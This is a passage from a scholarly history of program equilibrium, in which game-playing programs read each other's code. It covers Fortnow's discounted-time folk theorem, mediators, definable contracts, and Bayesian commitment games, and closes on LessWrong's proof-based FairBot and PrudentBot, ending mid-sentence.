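Like Tennenholtz's players, who have to agree on a text, these players still have to agree on a plan in advance, although the rest of their devices can differ. Kalai and colleagues compared this to a real-estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They thought the two would probably choose the same contract if they could talk first, even if nothing they said was binding.

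Fortnow remarked that the technique would also work in Tennenholtz's model if players could choose their programs at random. However, the technique would need a richer language than Tennenholtz's, because players who draw different numbers submit different texts, and Tennenholtz's programs can't distinguish this harmless difference from any other.

### Charging for time

Fortnow's approach came from computational complexity theory. In *Discounted Time* (2008), a post on his blog that August, he complained that computer scientists put a hard limit on running time, as if one would be happy with an answer after an hour but miserable if it took 61 minutes. Economists usually assume that a reward loses value gradually as one waits for it. He suggested treating computation the same way, multiplying the value of an answer by $\delta^t$ if it takes $t$ steps, where $\delta$ is slightly less than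 1. He wrote that he wasn't sure what to do with the idea, and didn't mention programs that read each other. By December he had applied it to program equilibrium, and he presented the paper at a conference at Stanford in July 2009.

Fortnow thought of $\delta$ as about $1 - 10^{-12}$. A program that takes a million steps then loses a millionth of its owner's payoff, and one that takes a trillion steps loses about 63 per cent. Players may submit any program, and their payoffs depend on whether the programs answer:

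| | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Both programs answer, with $a_1$ and $a_2$** | $\delta^{t_1} u_1(a_1, a_2)$ | $\delta^{t_2} u_2(a_1, a_2)$ |
| **Only player 1's program answers** | $\delta^{t_1} \max_b u_1(a_1, b)$ | 0 |
| **Only player 2's program answers** | 0 | $\delta^{t_2} \max_b u_2(b, a_2)$ |
| **Neither program answers** | 0 | 0 |

Each player's payoff is reduced only for the time their own program takes. If one program never outputs a move, the other player gets the best payoff possible for their own program's move. With J. V. Howard's payoffs, this is almost 2 for a player who cooperates and almost 3 for one who defects.

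These rules allow Howard's original plan of simulating the opponent, since players now have a reason to avoid an endless regress. They also remove the need for Nakayama's umpire, who inspected the programs beforehand. But the payoffs must not be negative, or a player could escape a loss by submitting a program that never answers. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, noted that discounting would also give players a reason to delay a negative payoff.

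The payoffs are now always defined, but they can't always be computed. Suppose Row's program has cooperated and Column's is still running. Row gets 2, minus the discount, if Column's program never outputs a move, and 0 if it eventually defects. No general method can determine which will happen, so an organiser who had to pay the players might never know how much to pay Row.

### Fortnow's folk theorem

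In equilibrium, each player writes a string of random bits into their program, which then does the following:

1. It checks whether the opponent's program has the expected text, apart from the random string.
2. If so, it combines the two strings bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. A table in the program assigns a pair of moves to each possible result, and the program plays its own part of that pair.
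3. If not, it runs the opponent's program on the two texts to find out its move, and plays the reply that is worst for the opponent.

The players need only one bit each to toss a fair coin between (C, D) and (D, C). The jointly controlled lottery comes from Kalai and colleagues, but Fortnow's punishment is new. Tennenholtz's programs respond to any mismatch with a fixed strategy, whereas Fortnow's determine what the deviator will do.

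The theorem applies to finite two-player games with non-negative payoffs in which each player could get more than a certain minimum. For any correlated play that gives both players at least this minimum on average, and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is some $\delta < 1$ for which the program game has a Nash equilibrium where each player's average payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of their payoff from that play. The payoffs match only approximately because the programs take some time to run and a finite string of bits can't produce every probability.

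Fortnow's description of the minimum is confusing. He used both "pure minimax" and "pure maximin" for it, and Fortnow kept "pure minimax" in the abstract of the published version. His formulas are for a minimax in pure strategies, with the players' payoff functions swapped. If one corrects the swap, the two quantities for player $i$ against player $j$ are

$$\text{pure minimax} = \min_{a_j} \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, a_j), \qquad \text{pure maximin} = \max_{a_i} \min_{a_j} u_i(a_i, a_j).$$

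In matching pennies, they are as far apart as they can be. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser 0:

- The pure minimax payoff is 1. The opponent has to fix a side first, and the player can then beat it.
- The ordinary minimax payoff, which allows mixed strategies, is 1/2. An opponent who tosses a coin holds the player to this.
- The pure maximin payoff is 0. The player has to fix a side first, and the opponent can then beat it.

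Fortnow's proof supports reading the minimum in his theorem as the pure maximin payoff. The punisher runs the deviator's program and then chooses a reply, so the deviator in effect moves first and gets at most the pure maximin. If the minimum were the pure minimax instead, the theorem would cover no outcomes in matching pennies, because each player would need a payoff of 1 and their payoffs sum to 1. The theorem would also be more restrictive than the others, because the pure minimax payoff is never lower than the mixed one, yet Fortnow presented it as more general.

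This allows very unequal agreements. Suppose the programs hold a lottery that Row wins nine times out of ten, so Row gets about 0.9 and Column about 0.1. If Column submits any other program that answers, Row's program determines which side it will show and beats it. Column then gets 0, so Column does better by accepting 0.1. Under the theorems of Tennenholtz and of Kalai and colleagues, Column gets at least 1/2.

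Fortnow's programs are deterministic, so Column would have to toss a coin before submitting one, and Row's program could then determine the result. In Tennenholtz's model, a program can make a random choice when it runs, and nobody can predict the result from its text. In the commitment game, neutral devices hide the player's move. Players can therefore secure the ordinary minimax payoff in these last two models, but not in Fortnow's. This makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because all three quantities are 1.

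### When checking costs too much

The theorem excludes games in which a player can never get more than the minimum. Fortnow gave this example:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays U** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Row plays D** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the players choose between (U, L) and (D, R) with a fair coin, Row gets 1 and Column gets 3. Both payoffs are individually rational. But Row can never get more than 1, and playing U guarantees that payoff. Reading Column's program takes time, so Row does slightly better with a program that plays U immediately.

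The players also can't get 1 and 3 in equilibrium without reading each other's programs. To get these payoffs, Column would always play R and Row would play U two thirds of the time, but Column would then rather play L, which gives 5 instead of 4 against U. No equilibrium in Fortnow's model gives payoffs close to (1, 3), although Tennenholtz's theorem includes them. Even a tiny loss in payoff from checking matters here, because Row gains nothing from the agreement.

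### Naming the largest integer

Fortnow's method also works in some games with infinitely many moves, such as one in which each player names an integer. The player who names the larger integer gets 100, and if they tie, each gets 50. The ordinary game has no Nash equilibrium, because a player can always improve their chances by naming a larger integer.

Fortnow found a program equilibrium that gives each player nearly 50. Each program outputs 1 if the other program has the expected text. Otherwise, it runs the other program and outputs that program's number plus 1. A player who instead submits a program that outputs a billion therefore loses, because the other player's program outputs a billion and one.

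Fortnow and Santhanam studied the same game with discounting, but without letting the programs read each other. In every equilibrium of the kind they defined, the payoffs fall to 0 as the discount becomes weaker, because both players spend so much time producing large numbers that the prize loses its value. Discounting alone gives the game an equilibrium, but the players can share the prize only if their programs can also read each other.

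### The three theorems side by side

| | Tennenholtz | Kalai and colleagues | Fortnow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Players submit** | Programs without loops | Devices from a specified space | Any programs |
| **Random choices happen** | When programs run | When players choose devices | When players choose programs |
| **Kind of play** | Independent mixing | Correlated | Correlated |
| **Lowest payoff** | Mixed minimax | Mixed minimax | Pure maximin, according to the proof |
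| **Number of players** | Any | Two, with an extension to more | Two |
| **Payoffs reached** | Exactly | Exactly | Approximately |
| **Conditions on the game** | Finite | Finite | Finite, payoffs not negative, both players able to get more than the minimum |

For two players, the commitment theorem covers all of Tennenholtz's payoffs, as well as those that players can reach only by correlating their actions. Fortnow's theorem covers even lower payoffs in games like matching pennies, but it leaves out some games that the other two theorems include.

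### Whom the two papers cite

The Howard in the article by Kalai and colleagues is clearly Nigel Howard, because they cite *Paradoxes of Rationality* and describe its series of levels. Their reference list does not include McAfee, J. V. Howard or Rubinstein. In their 2007 draft, they mentioned Rubinstein, but only for a 1979 work on repeated games.

Kalai and his coauthors wrote that many authors already knew results of this type, and that earlier work had established only partial folk theorems. They discuss Tennenholtz's theorem and a 1991 theorem about players who act through agents, which Kalai coauthored. They don't discuss Rubinstein's theorem for programs that read each other, which would have been a good example. Kalai had also published an article on negotiation before a prisoner's dilemma in 1981, three years before McAfee's typescript. He could therefore have come to conditional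 commitments through his own earlier work, without knowing McAfee's or J. V. Howard's. The published article acknowledges only research grants. The draft also thanks Sandeep Baliga for pointing out a connection with research on several firms that deal with the same agent.

None of the eight references in the December 2008 version of Fortnow's paper is by McAfee, Rubinstein or either Howard, and Fortnow described Tennenholtz's model as the first of its kind. He thanked Ehud Kalai, Balázs Szentes and Rakesh Vohra for their insights, as well as audiences at Northwestern and at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Neither his paper nor the one by Kalai and coauthors mentions a rationalist forum. The only blog in either reference list is Fortnow's own, whose readers he thanked for comments on discounted time.

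Less than a year later, Fortnow and Santhanam cited Binmore and Canning, as well as Rubinstein's 1998 textbook, on bounded rationality and the limits of computation. The textbook refers readers to both McAfee and J. V. Howard, but for program equilibrium Fortnow and Santhanam cited only Tennenholtz and an earlier paper by Fortnow. They may not have read the textbook's references to McAfee and Howard, or may not have seen the connection.

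## 2009 to 2013: coalitions, private information and comparing what programs do

Tennenholtz's agreements are safe against one player breaking them, but not always against several breaking them together. His theorem also assumes that everyone knows everyone's payoffs, and his programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Four papers published between 2009 and 2013 dealt with these limits, and Tennenholtz coauthored the earliest.

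### Agreements that groups can't break

In a *strong equilibrium*, no group of players, including a single player, can change strategies together so that every member gains. Such equilibria are rare. The prisoner's dilemma has none, because if both players cooperate, either one gains by defecting, and if both defect, they both gain by switching to cooperation together.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, made more agreements stable by adding a *mediator*, a reliable party that can ask players for the right to play on their behalf. They had presented the idea at an artificial intelligence conference in 2006. The mediator chooses moves by a rule fixed in advance, based on the messages it receives. Players can decline to use it and choose a move directly, as in the voluntary commitment games of Kalai and colleagues.

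Take a dilemma with three players who each start with 3. Cooperating costs a player 3 and gives each of the other two players 2:

| Number who cooperate | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 3 |

A player gets 3 more by defecting, whatever the others do, so without a mediator all three defect and get 3 each. Suppose a mediator cooperates for everyone if all three authorise it, and otherwise defects for those who did. A player who is alone in not authorising it faces two defectors and gets at most 3. Two players who don't authorise it face one defector and get at most 6 between them, compared with 8 if they had authorised it. The three can't all gain by deviating together, because their total is highest when everyone cooperates. Authorising the mediator is therefore a strong equilibrium.

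Tennenholtz's punishing program would also resist deviations by pairs in this game, since defection is the right response to any deviation. In other games the right punishment may depend on which players deviate together. His program treats two deviators as if only the lower-numbered one had deviated, whereas a mediator has a record of exactly which players have authorised it. The mediator can also coordinate the moves of everyone it plays for without a jointly controlled lottery.

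Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that mediators can make agreements stable against deviations by groups in a rich class of settings, but in some games no mediator can do this. Suppose three people divide 3 pounds by majority vote. Whatever they agree, the two who get least can outvote the third and share that person's money between them. A mediator can't prevent this by voting on the third person's behalf, because that vote would still lose two to one.

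In *Routing Mediators* (2007), Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compared mediators with different amounts of information. They found that a natural class of these mediators can secure fair and efficient outcomes as "super-strong" equilibria, in which no group can help one of its members without hurting another member.

### Contracts written in arithmetic

Peters and Szentes (2012), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, wanted players to be able to make conditional agreements without a third party. In a working-paper version, Peters and Szentes (2009) explained why this is difficult if contracts depend on actions. Suppose two firms each promise to charge a high price if the other does, and otherwise to sell at cost. They keep their promises whether both charge the high price or both sell at cost, so a third party has to choose between the two outcomes. Other contracts are contradictory, as when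 two shops each promise to undercut the other.

Peters and Szentes modelled a better kind of contract on a tax rule. Pennsylvania exempts people who work there but live in another state, provided that their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement. If the other state exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally, Pennsylvania would have no reason to exempt that state's residents in return. The other state's law therefore has to be reciprocal too, which makes the definition circular. Peters and Szentes fixed a general language, that of arithmetic, and showed that it already contains the contracts the players need. They rejected the simpler option of adding a "reciprocal contract" to the list of allowed contracts and declaring that two of them lead to mutual exemption, because this would assume the result.

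A contract in their model is a *definable function*. With two players, it is a formula $\varphi(n, b)$ that is true exactly when the contract permits move $b$ against an opponent whose contract has Gödel code $n$. If a contract permits several moves, the player chooses among them after everyone has seen the contracts. Write $[c]$ for the code of a text $c$, and $\langle x \rangle$ for the text whose code is $x$. They built a self-recognising contract as follows:

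1. Start from a template with a blank, $x$:

$$c_x(n) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } n = [\langle x \rangle(x)], \\ D & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\langle x \rangle(x)$ is the text $\langle x \rangle$ with the number $x$ written in its own blank.

2. The template is a text, so it has a code. Call this $\gamma$.
3. Write $\gamma$ in the template's blank to get the contract $c_\gamma$, which cooperates if $n = [\langle \gamma \rangle(\gamma)]$. But $\langle \gamma \rangle$ is the template, and the template with $\gamma$ in its blank is $c_\gamma$. The contract therefore cooperates only with its own copy.

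This is McAfee's construction with formulas in place of programs. When players have different roles, each template has one blank for every player, so every contract can refer to all the others.

If nobody randomises, the players can sustain an outcome exactly when it gives each of them at least the pure minimax payoff. For two players, these are the outcomes that Rubinstein called enforceable. Peters and Szentes extended this to games with more players and proved that no other outcome is possible. Their proof uses a contract that permits every move. A player who submits it chooses a move only after the other contracts have taken effect, so the opponents can't respond to the move as Fortnow's punishing program does. Peters and Szentes also noticed that Tennenholtz's theorem had not ruled out program equilibria below the minimax payoff.

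These contracts punish only a player who deviates alone. If two players deviate, the others carry on as agreed. In the three-player dilemma above, two players could therefore defect together and get 5 each instead of 4.

### What the language can't express

Peters and Szentes used formulas instead of programs to avoid the halting problem. A program may run forever, but a formula of arithmetic is either true or false, so every combination of contracts has a definite result, though people may not be able to find out what it is. The equilibrium contracts only compare codes, which a computer can do, but a deviator could write a contract that permits one move if some unsolved conjecture is true and another if it is false, and a court might never be able to enforce it.

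The working paper overstates another advantage of formulas. It claims that a contract can cooperate with every contract that represents the same function as a given one, however that contract is written. But for any statement $S$ of arithmetic, one can write a contract that behaves like the given contract if $S$ is true and differently if $S$ is false. A contract that recognised all equivalents of the given one would therefore provide a formula that separates true statements from false ones. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that arithmetic contains no such formula.

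A contract can, however, recognise every *program* that computes a given function, because arithmetic can describe what programs compute. Nakayama had shown that no program can recognise them all.

Tarski's theorem also rules out the contradictory contracts. "Do the opposite of what the other contract does" would have to apply to every possible contract, and no formula can do that. For the same reason, no one can write "do what the other contract does".

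### When a contract gives away a secret

In a *Bayesian game*, each player has private information, called their *type*. Peters and Szentes compared contracts with a *mechanism designer*, a central organiser who asks the players for their types and tells them what to do. Contracts can replace the organiser when everyone's type is known, but sometimes can't when types are private.

The working paper has an example in which Row is one of two equally likely types, and only Row knows which:

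| | Type 1, Column plays b₁ | Type 1, Column plays b₂ | Type 2, Column plays b₁ | Type 2, Column plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a₁** | 3, 3 | −1, 4 | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| **Row plays a₂** | 0, 4 | 2, −1 | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The players would like to play (a₁, b₁) if Row is type 1 and (a₂, b₂) if Row is type 2, which gives each of them 3. A designer can arrange this by asking Row for its type. Lying would reduce Row's payoff from 3 to 2, so Row tells the truth. If Column refuses to take part, the players fall back on the game's ordinary equilibrium, in which each player chooses among their moves with equal probability and Column gets 2.5.

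With contracts, Column's move can depend on Row's type only if Row submits a different contract for each type. Column could then submit a contract that permits both moves, read Row's contract and learn the type before choosing. Suppose Row is type 1 and punishes this by playing a₁ with probability $\pi$. Column gets

$$3\pi + 4(1-\pi) = 4 - \pi \ \text{ from b}_1, \qquad 4\pi - (1-\pi) = 5\pi - 1 \ \text{ from b}_2.$$

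Row does the most damage at $\pi = 5/6$, where both equal $19/6$, or about 3.17. The calculation for type 2 is the same with the moves reversed. Column therefore gets more than 3 by breaking the agreement, whatever Row does, so no contracts can sustain it.

In a similar game with different payoffs, each type of Row has a move that leaves Column with 0. Contracts can then achieve as much as a designer can. Row has two contracts, one for each type, and each names the code of Column's contract. Column's contract names the codes of both of Row's. Contracts can also achieve everything a designer can if the players' types are independent and each player's payoff depends only on their own type, because a deviator then can't benefit from what they learn about the others.

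Peters and Szentes proved that punishing different deviations differently adds nothing, so contracts that do this cannot rescue the failed agreement. Suppose that for every punishment $P$ there were some commitment $f(P)$ that a deviator could never combine with it. The deviator could copy the others' contracts into a new contract that finds the punishment $P$ they impose on it and commits its owner to $f(P)$. The deviator would then face $P$ while committed to $f(P)$, which contradicts the assumption. So there is at least one punishment that the deviator can combine with any commitment. Programs that used the same construction could end up simulating each other forever.

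### Forges's commitment devices

Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, reached a more favourable result. The players make conditional commitments at the "interim" stage, when each knows their own type but not the others'. They can achieve exactly the payoffs that meet these conditions:

- They are feasible.
- They are *incentive compatible*, so no type gains by posing as another.
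- They are *interim individually rational*, so no type gets less than the others could hold it to if that player refused to take part.

The agreement that fails for Peters and Szentes meets all of these conditions. Row does worse by pretending to be the other type, and can limit Column's payoff to 2.5 by choosing at random.

The two theorems are consistent because they are about different sets of contracts. Celik and Peters explain in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* (2016) that Forges avoids an infinite regress by restricting the contracts available to the players, while Peters and Szentes take a different approach. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe Forges's devices as conditioning on the identity of the other players' devices, much like those of Kalai and colleagues.

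In the example, the restrictions must stop Column from using Row's type after breaking the agreement, since Column could otherwise get at least 19/6. A space of devices can ensure this if the agreed device is the only one that responds to Row's type, and if a player who doesn't commit must choose a move without seeing Row's device. Peters and Szentes's result therefore suits contracts that everyone can read before acting, such as tax laws. Forges's theorem requires someone to decide which devices exist, but nobody has to choose the outcome for the players. A single universal commitment game, whose devices never randomise, has an equilibrium for every payoff in the theorem. Kalai and colleagues had proved the same for two players without private information.

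Private information also changes how commitment relates to repetition. Without it, players can get essentially the same payoffs from conditional commitments in a one-shot game as from an infinitely repeated game. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* (Forges, 2012) shows that, in a class of games with independent private values, commitments in a single play can still achieve every equilibrium payoff of the repeated game, but the repeated game can no longer achieve every commitment payoff. It achieves only payoffs that players can also get in equilibria where they reveal their types completely.

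### Cooperating with whoever cooperates

The problem of the extra space was still open. Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge wanted programs to respond to what an opponent's program does rather than how it was written. They first considered a program that cooperates if the opponent's program has the same meaning as its own but, as Nakayama had shown, no program can always check this. They then proposed a more modest condition, under which a program cooperates if the opponent's program cooperates when run against it, and otherwise defects.

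To make this precise, they borrowed from *model checking*, a technique for verifying hardware and software by testing whether a logical formula is true of a system's possible states. A strategy in their model is a decision tree with a condition on each branch. The conditions can refer to anyone's past, present or future moves, including the player's own. In a one-shot dilemma each player has just one condition, $\Phi_i$, for cooperating. An outcome is *stable* if every condition on the branches the players take is true of that outcome. For the dilemma, this means that

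$$a_i = C \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \Phi_i(a_1, a_2) \text{ is true, for each player } i.$$

The published article calls such outcomes "coherent". No program runs another, so there is no regress. The conditions work like a set of equations, which may have one solution, several or none:

| Row cooperates if and only if | Column cooperates if and only if | Stable outcomes, Row's move first |
|---|---|---|
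| (always cooperates) | Row cooperates | (C, C) |
| Column cooperates | Row cooperates | (C, C) and (D, D) |
| Column cooperates | Row defects | none |
| both cooperate | at least one of them cooperates | (C, C), (D, C) and (D, D) |
| Row cooperates | Column cooperates | all four |

The second row of the table shows two players who both use the proposed condition. Mutual cooperation is stable, and neither player can end up cooperating with a defector. Column could rewrite the condition as "it is not the case that Row does not cooperate" without changing the outcome. Tennenholtz's program would treat this as a different text and defect.

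However, mutual defection is also stable. This is an old problem with two players who imitate each other, and it is hard to avoid. If Row's move depends only on Column's, and Column's only on Row's, there are either two stable outcomes or none.

Van der Hoek and colleagues didn't see this as an objection, since a game can also have several Nash equilibria or, without randomising, none. But a game must give the players definite payoffs for every pair of strategies before anyone can look for its equilibria. Peters and Szentes had made this complaint about price-matching promises. Whether imitation is an equilibrium also depends on what two imitators end up doing. With J. V. Howard's payoffs, if both cooperate, neither gains by switching. If both defect, Row can switch to unconditional cooperation, and Column's program will cooperate in return, which raises Row's payoff from 1 to 2.

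The published article compares coherent outcomes with ways of interpreting logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules. Coherence allows rules to support each other in a circle, so that Row cooperates because Column does and Column cooperates because Row does. The *answer set* interpretation, which the article describes as the dominant one, rules out circular support, so the only outcome for two imitators is mutual defection. Barasz and colleagues presented programs in 2014 that act on proofs, and these resolve the same circularity by cooperating.

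Van der Hoek and colleagues found a condition that guarantees exactly one coherent outcome. No decision may depend on itself, either directly or through other decisions, so one can work out the moves in order. Two TIT-FOR-TAT players in a repeated dilemma meet this condition because they respond only to earlier rounds, and their only coherent outcome is cooperation throughout. In a one-shot game, the condition requires at least one player not to respond to the other's move, so the proposed program does not meet it when playing against its copy.

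### Why finding a stable outcome is hard

A computer can quickly check whether a given outcome is stable. Deciding whether a stable outcome exists is *NP-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. A standard NP-complete problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. The proof turns this problem into a meeting between players.

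1. Each variable gets a player with two moves, one for true and one for false. The player's condition for "true" is that the player makes that move, so either move is justified.
2. One more player can act or do nothing, and does nothing if and only if the formula is false and that player acts.

If the extra player does nothing, the condition for doing nothing is false, so the outcome isn't stable. If the player acts, the outcome is stable only if that condition is false, which requires the formula to be true. The stable outcomes therefore match the formula's solutions one for one, so counting them is as hard as counting the solutions. The difficulty comes from the number of players and rounds, since two players in a one-shot dilemma have only four outcomes to check.

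### Whom the authors credited

The MaRDI index lists nineteen references for *Strong mediated equilibrium* and gives titles for fifteen of them. Of those fifteen, only *Program Equilibrium* is about programs that read each other. J. V. Howard's article is unlikely to be among the four untitled references, because the index gives its title elsewhere.

Peters and Szentes also traced the idea in computer science to Tennenholtz, and through him to von Neumann. Their 2009 working paper cites Anderlini's 1990 article and Canning's 1992 article for machines that refer to themselves, but not J. V. Howard, McAfee or Rubinstein, although Anderlini's article cites Howard. Forges cited Tennenholtz, Kalai and coauthors, and Peters and Szentes. Her reference list in the economics database IDEAS includes neither Howard nor McAfee, but three entries have no title, and the database could easily have missed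 an unpublished typescript.

Only van der Hoek and colleagues mentioned work from before Tennenholtz, and only in the published article. The 2010 version mentions Kalai and coauthors, Fortnow, and Peters and Szentes, but nobody before Tennenholtz. The journal article quotes Howard, describes the BASIC program in a footnote and discusses the point about extra spaces, so at least one of the three had read Howard's paper by then. The article doesn't mention McAfee, although Howard does.

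Van der Hoek and colleagues proposed a condition close to that of the modal agents, which cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will. They can't have taken it from the 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues, because it is already in the 2010 version of their article, and the journal accepted the article in November 2011. By 2009, contributors to rationalist forums were discussing programs that read each other, and those discussions could have influenced the work. But neither version of the article cites a forum post or uses proofs about the opponent. Both start from Tennenholtz's comparison of texts and reach the new condition through model checking, so independent discovery is more likely.

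## 2009 to 2014: modal agents and whom their authors credited

If two programs each cooperate exactly when the other does, they can consistently both cooperate or both defect. Van der Hoek and colleagues had no rule for choosing between these outcomes. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking, got cooperation by having the programs search for proofs. Vladimir Slepnev, who posted there as cousin_it, published the main idea in 2010, a year after a first post on programs that read each other.

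### Programs with the same beginning

In the 2009 post *Reformalizing PD*, Slepnev imagined a tournament in which each program receives its opponent's text, as in J. V. Howard's. Slepnev's entry starts with a fixed passage, PREFIX, which makes the program cooperate at once if the opponent's text starts with the same passage. Otherwise the rest of the program runs, and its author can write that part freely.

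Sharing PREFIX is close to Howard's idea of a shared subroutine. Howard's version was hard to build because a program could contain the subroutine and ignore its result. PREFIX avoids this problem by running first and settling the move before the rest of the program can interfere. Two programs that share PREFIX cooperate however much the rest of their code differs, whereas Nakayama's relatives could differ only in idle instructions.

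Slepnev first thought that every author would gain by adding PREFIX, so everyone would eventually cooperate. A reader pointed out that a program with PREFIX can no longer defect against others that have it. Some of those programs might also cooperate with outsiders, and an outsider could exploit them. Slepnev corrected the post.

The authors also have to agree on one PREFIX. One commenter suggested that authors who couldn't talk beforehand would all pick the version that comes first alphabetically. Another objected that the test rejects a program if the passage contains even one extra remark, and proposed that programs analyse formal models of each other instead. This commenter mentioned model checking, which van der Hoek and colleagues used a year later. Model checking was already well known, so the mention is only weak evidence of contact.

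In a second tournament, programs can't read each other, but they can run each other in a simulator and can use random numbers to keep the simulations from running forever. Slepnev asked when such a program would cooperate with a copy of itself. Suppose it stops with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise simulates its opponent twice. Each simulation then leads to $2(1-\varepsilon)$ more on average, so the process is certain to end only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 1/2. Oesterheld's later program simulates its opponent once at each level, so any positive $\varepsilon$ is enough.

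### Cooperation by proof

In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Slepnev replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. The post starts with a puzzle about a single program that searches all proofs up to some enormous length for one showing that it will return 1. If it finds such a proof, it returns 1, and otherwise 0. Slepnev argued that the program returns 1, though several readers expected 0 because the search seems to have nothing to start from.

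In the second puzzle, two programs each look for a proof that they will both return the same value. A program returns 1, meaning cooperation, if it finds a proof, and 0 otherwise. The two may use different limits on proof length and different proof systems. Slepnev argued that they cooperate, and presented this as a formal version of a strategy that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had proposed.

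Both answers depend on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Suppose that, for some statement, the system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true". By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Writing $\Box\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ has a proof in the system" and $\vdash$ for "the system proves",

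$$\text{if } \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \quad\text{then } \vdash \varphi.$$

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ only for statements $\varphi$ that it can prove anyway, even though proofs are supposed to establish truths. If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the implication is equivalent to the system's consistency. A consistent system can't prove "0 = 1", so it can't prove its own consistency either, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

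The program in the first puzzle is written so that if there is a proof that it returns 1, then it returns 1. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that the program returns 1. If the length limit is high enough, the program finds that proof and returns 1.

Slepnev wrote out the argument on the forum's wiki, in a page also called *AI cooperation in practice*. His example is a program that looks first for a proof that it returns 1, then 2, then 3, and returns 0 if it finds none. A reader asked why the same reasoning doesn't show that it returns 2. The reasoning fails for 2 because the program looks for proofs about 1 first, so a proof that it returns 2 would not be enough to make it return 2.

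The second puzzle also shows how searching for a proof differs from acting on the truth. Suppose a player must cooperate exactly when both moves are the same, and the opponent is a program that always defects. If the player defects, the moves match and the player should have cooperated, but if the player cooperates, they differ and the player should have defected. Slepnev's program avoids this contradiction because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the moves will match. It can't find one, since it would then cooperate and the moves would differ, so it defects. The moves therefore match, but no proof of this is short enough for the program to find.

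### When Slepnev found the proof

LaVictoire and colleagues cite Slepnev's proof from an unpublished draft of 2012, but it had appeared earlier in *AI cooperation in practice*, which another LessWrong post linked to on 9 October 2010. Slepnev called the proof tentative and had studied the subject for only four days. One reader asked whether all the steps would fit within the program's length limit. Answering this requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which researchers later worked out for programs of this kind.

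In June 2013, the forum announcement of Barasz and colleagues' paper credited cousin_it's 2010 post with the algorithm they had named FairBot. The algorithm was therefore discovered before the 2012 draft.

### How the forum found Tennenholtz

The earliest known LessWrong post to name Tennenholtz is Slepnev's *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"*, from 2012. About a month earlier, Slepnev had learned by accident that academics were already studying what the forum called "quining cooperation". The post lists the papers by Tennenholtz, Fortnow, and Peters and Szentes, but not those by McAfee or J. V. Howard.

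Slepnev had looked for earlier work and missed it, as had Patrick LaVictoire, then a mathematics postdoc, who searched at Slepnev's request. Slepnev blamed a poor choice of keywords, and thought Fortnow's paper had turned up during a search for work on making decisions with limited computing time.

This is good evidence that the forum reinvented cooperation between exact copies. The account is Slepnev's own, but in it he gave up a claim to originality, and neither man would have needed to search for the papers if he had already known them. The forum may also have reinvented a method for correlated play, since Slepnev recognised an analogue of Benja Fallenstein's method in Fortnow's paper.

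Slepnev knew of no academic work on cooperation by proof. None of the earlier papers in the academic line contains it.

### FairBot

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky were among the six authors who developed Slepnev's idea at a workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein and Yudkowsky worked, hosted the workshop. In 2014 the group published two papers whose text is largely the same. Barasz and colleagues give the full theory, and LaVictoire and colleagues give a shorter version.

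FairBot cooperates with an opponent $X$ if PA proves that $X$ cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. It refers to its own text by quining. Slepnev's 2010 program searched for a proof that the two moves match, which is equivalent to FairBot's test if proofs can be of any length.

The proof that FairBot cooperates with its own copy takes two lines. By FairBot's definition, if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, then it does. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

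The papers also give a proof for two versions with different texts. Let $A$ be "the first cooperates with the second" and $B$ be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. From the two definitions, PA proves $\Box B \to A$ and $\Box A \to B$.
2. Anyone with a proof of "$A$ and $B$" also has a proof of each, so PA proves $\Box(A \land B) \to (\Box A \land \Box B)$.
3. Together these give $\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$.
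4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $A \land B$, so both programs cooperate.

The result depends on what the programs try to prove. If a program defects when it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, then by the same reasoning two copies of it both defect.

Two FairBots form a program equilibrium. If PA proves nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player who switches to another program therefore gets at most 2, from mutual cooperation, and at most 1 if FairBot defects.

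As defined, FairBot might search forever, because PA has infinitely many proofs. A runnable version would stop at proofs of length $N$, and it would still cooperate with its copy if $N$ is large enough. LaVictoire and colleagues warned that even then the computations might be intractably long.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 2 when it could get 3. PrudentBot corrects this. It cooperates with $X$ only if both of these hold:

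- PA proves that $X$ cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that $X$ defects against a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with an extra axiom, which states that PA is consistent. With J. V. Howard's payoffs, the programs in the first column earn the following:

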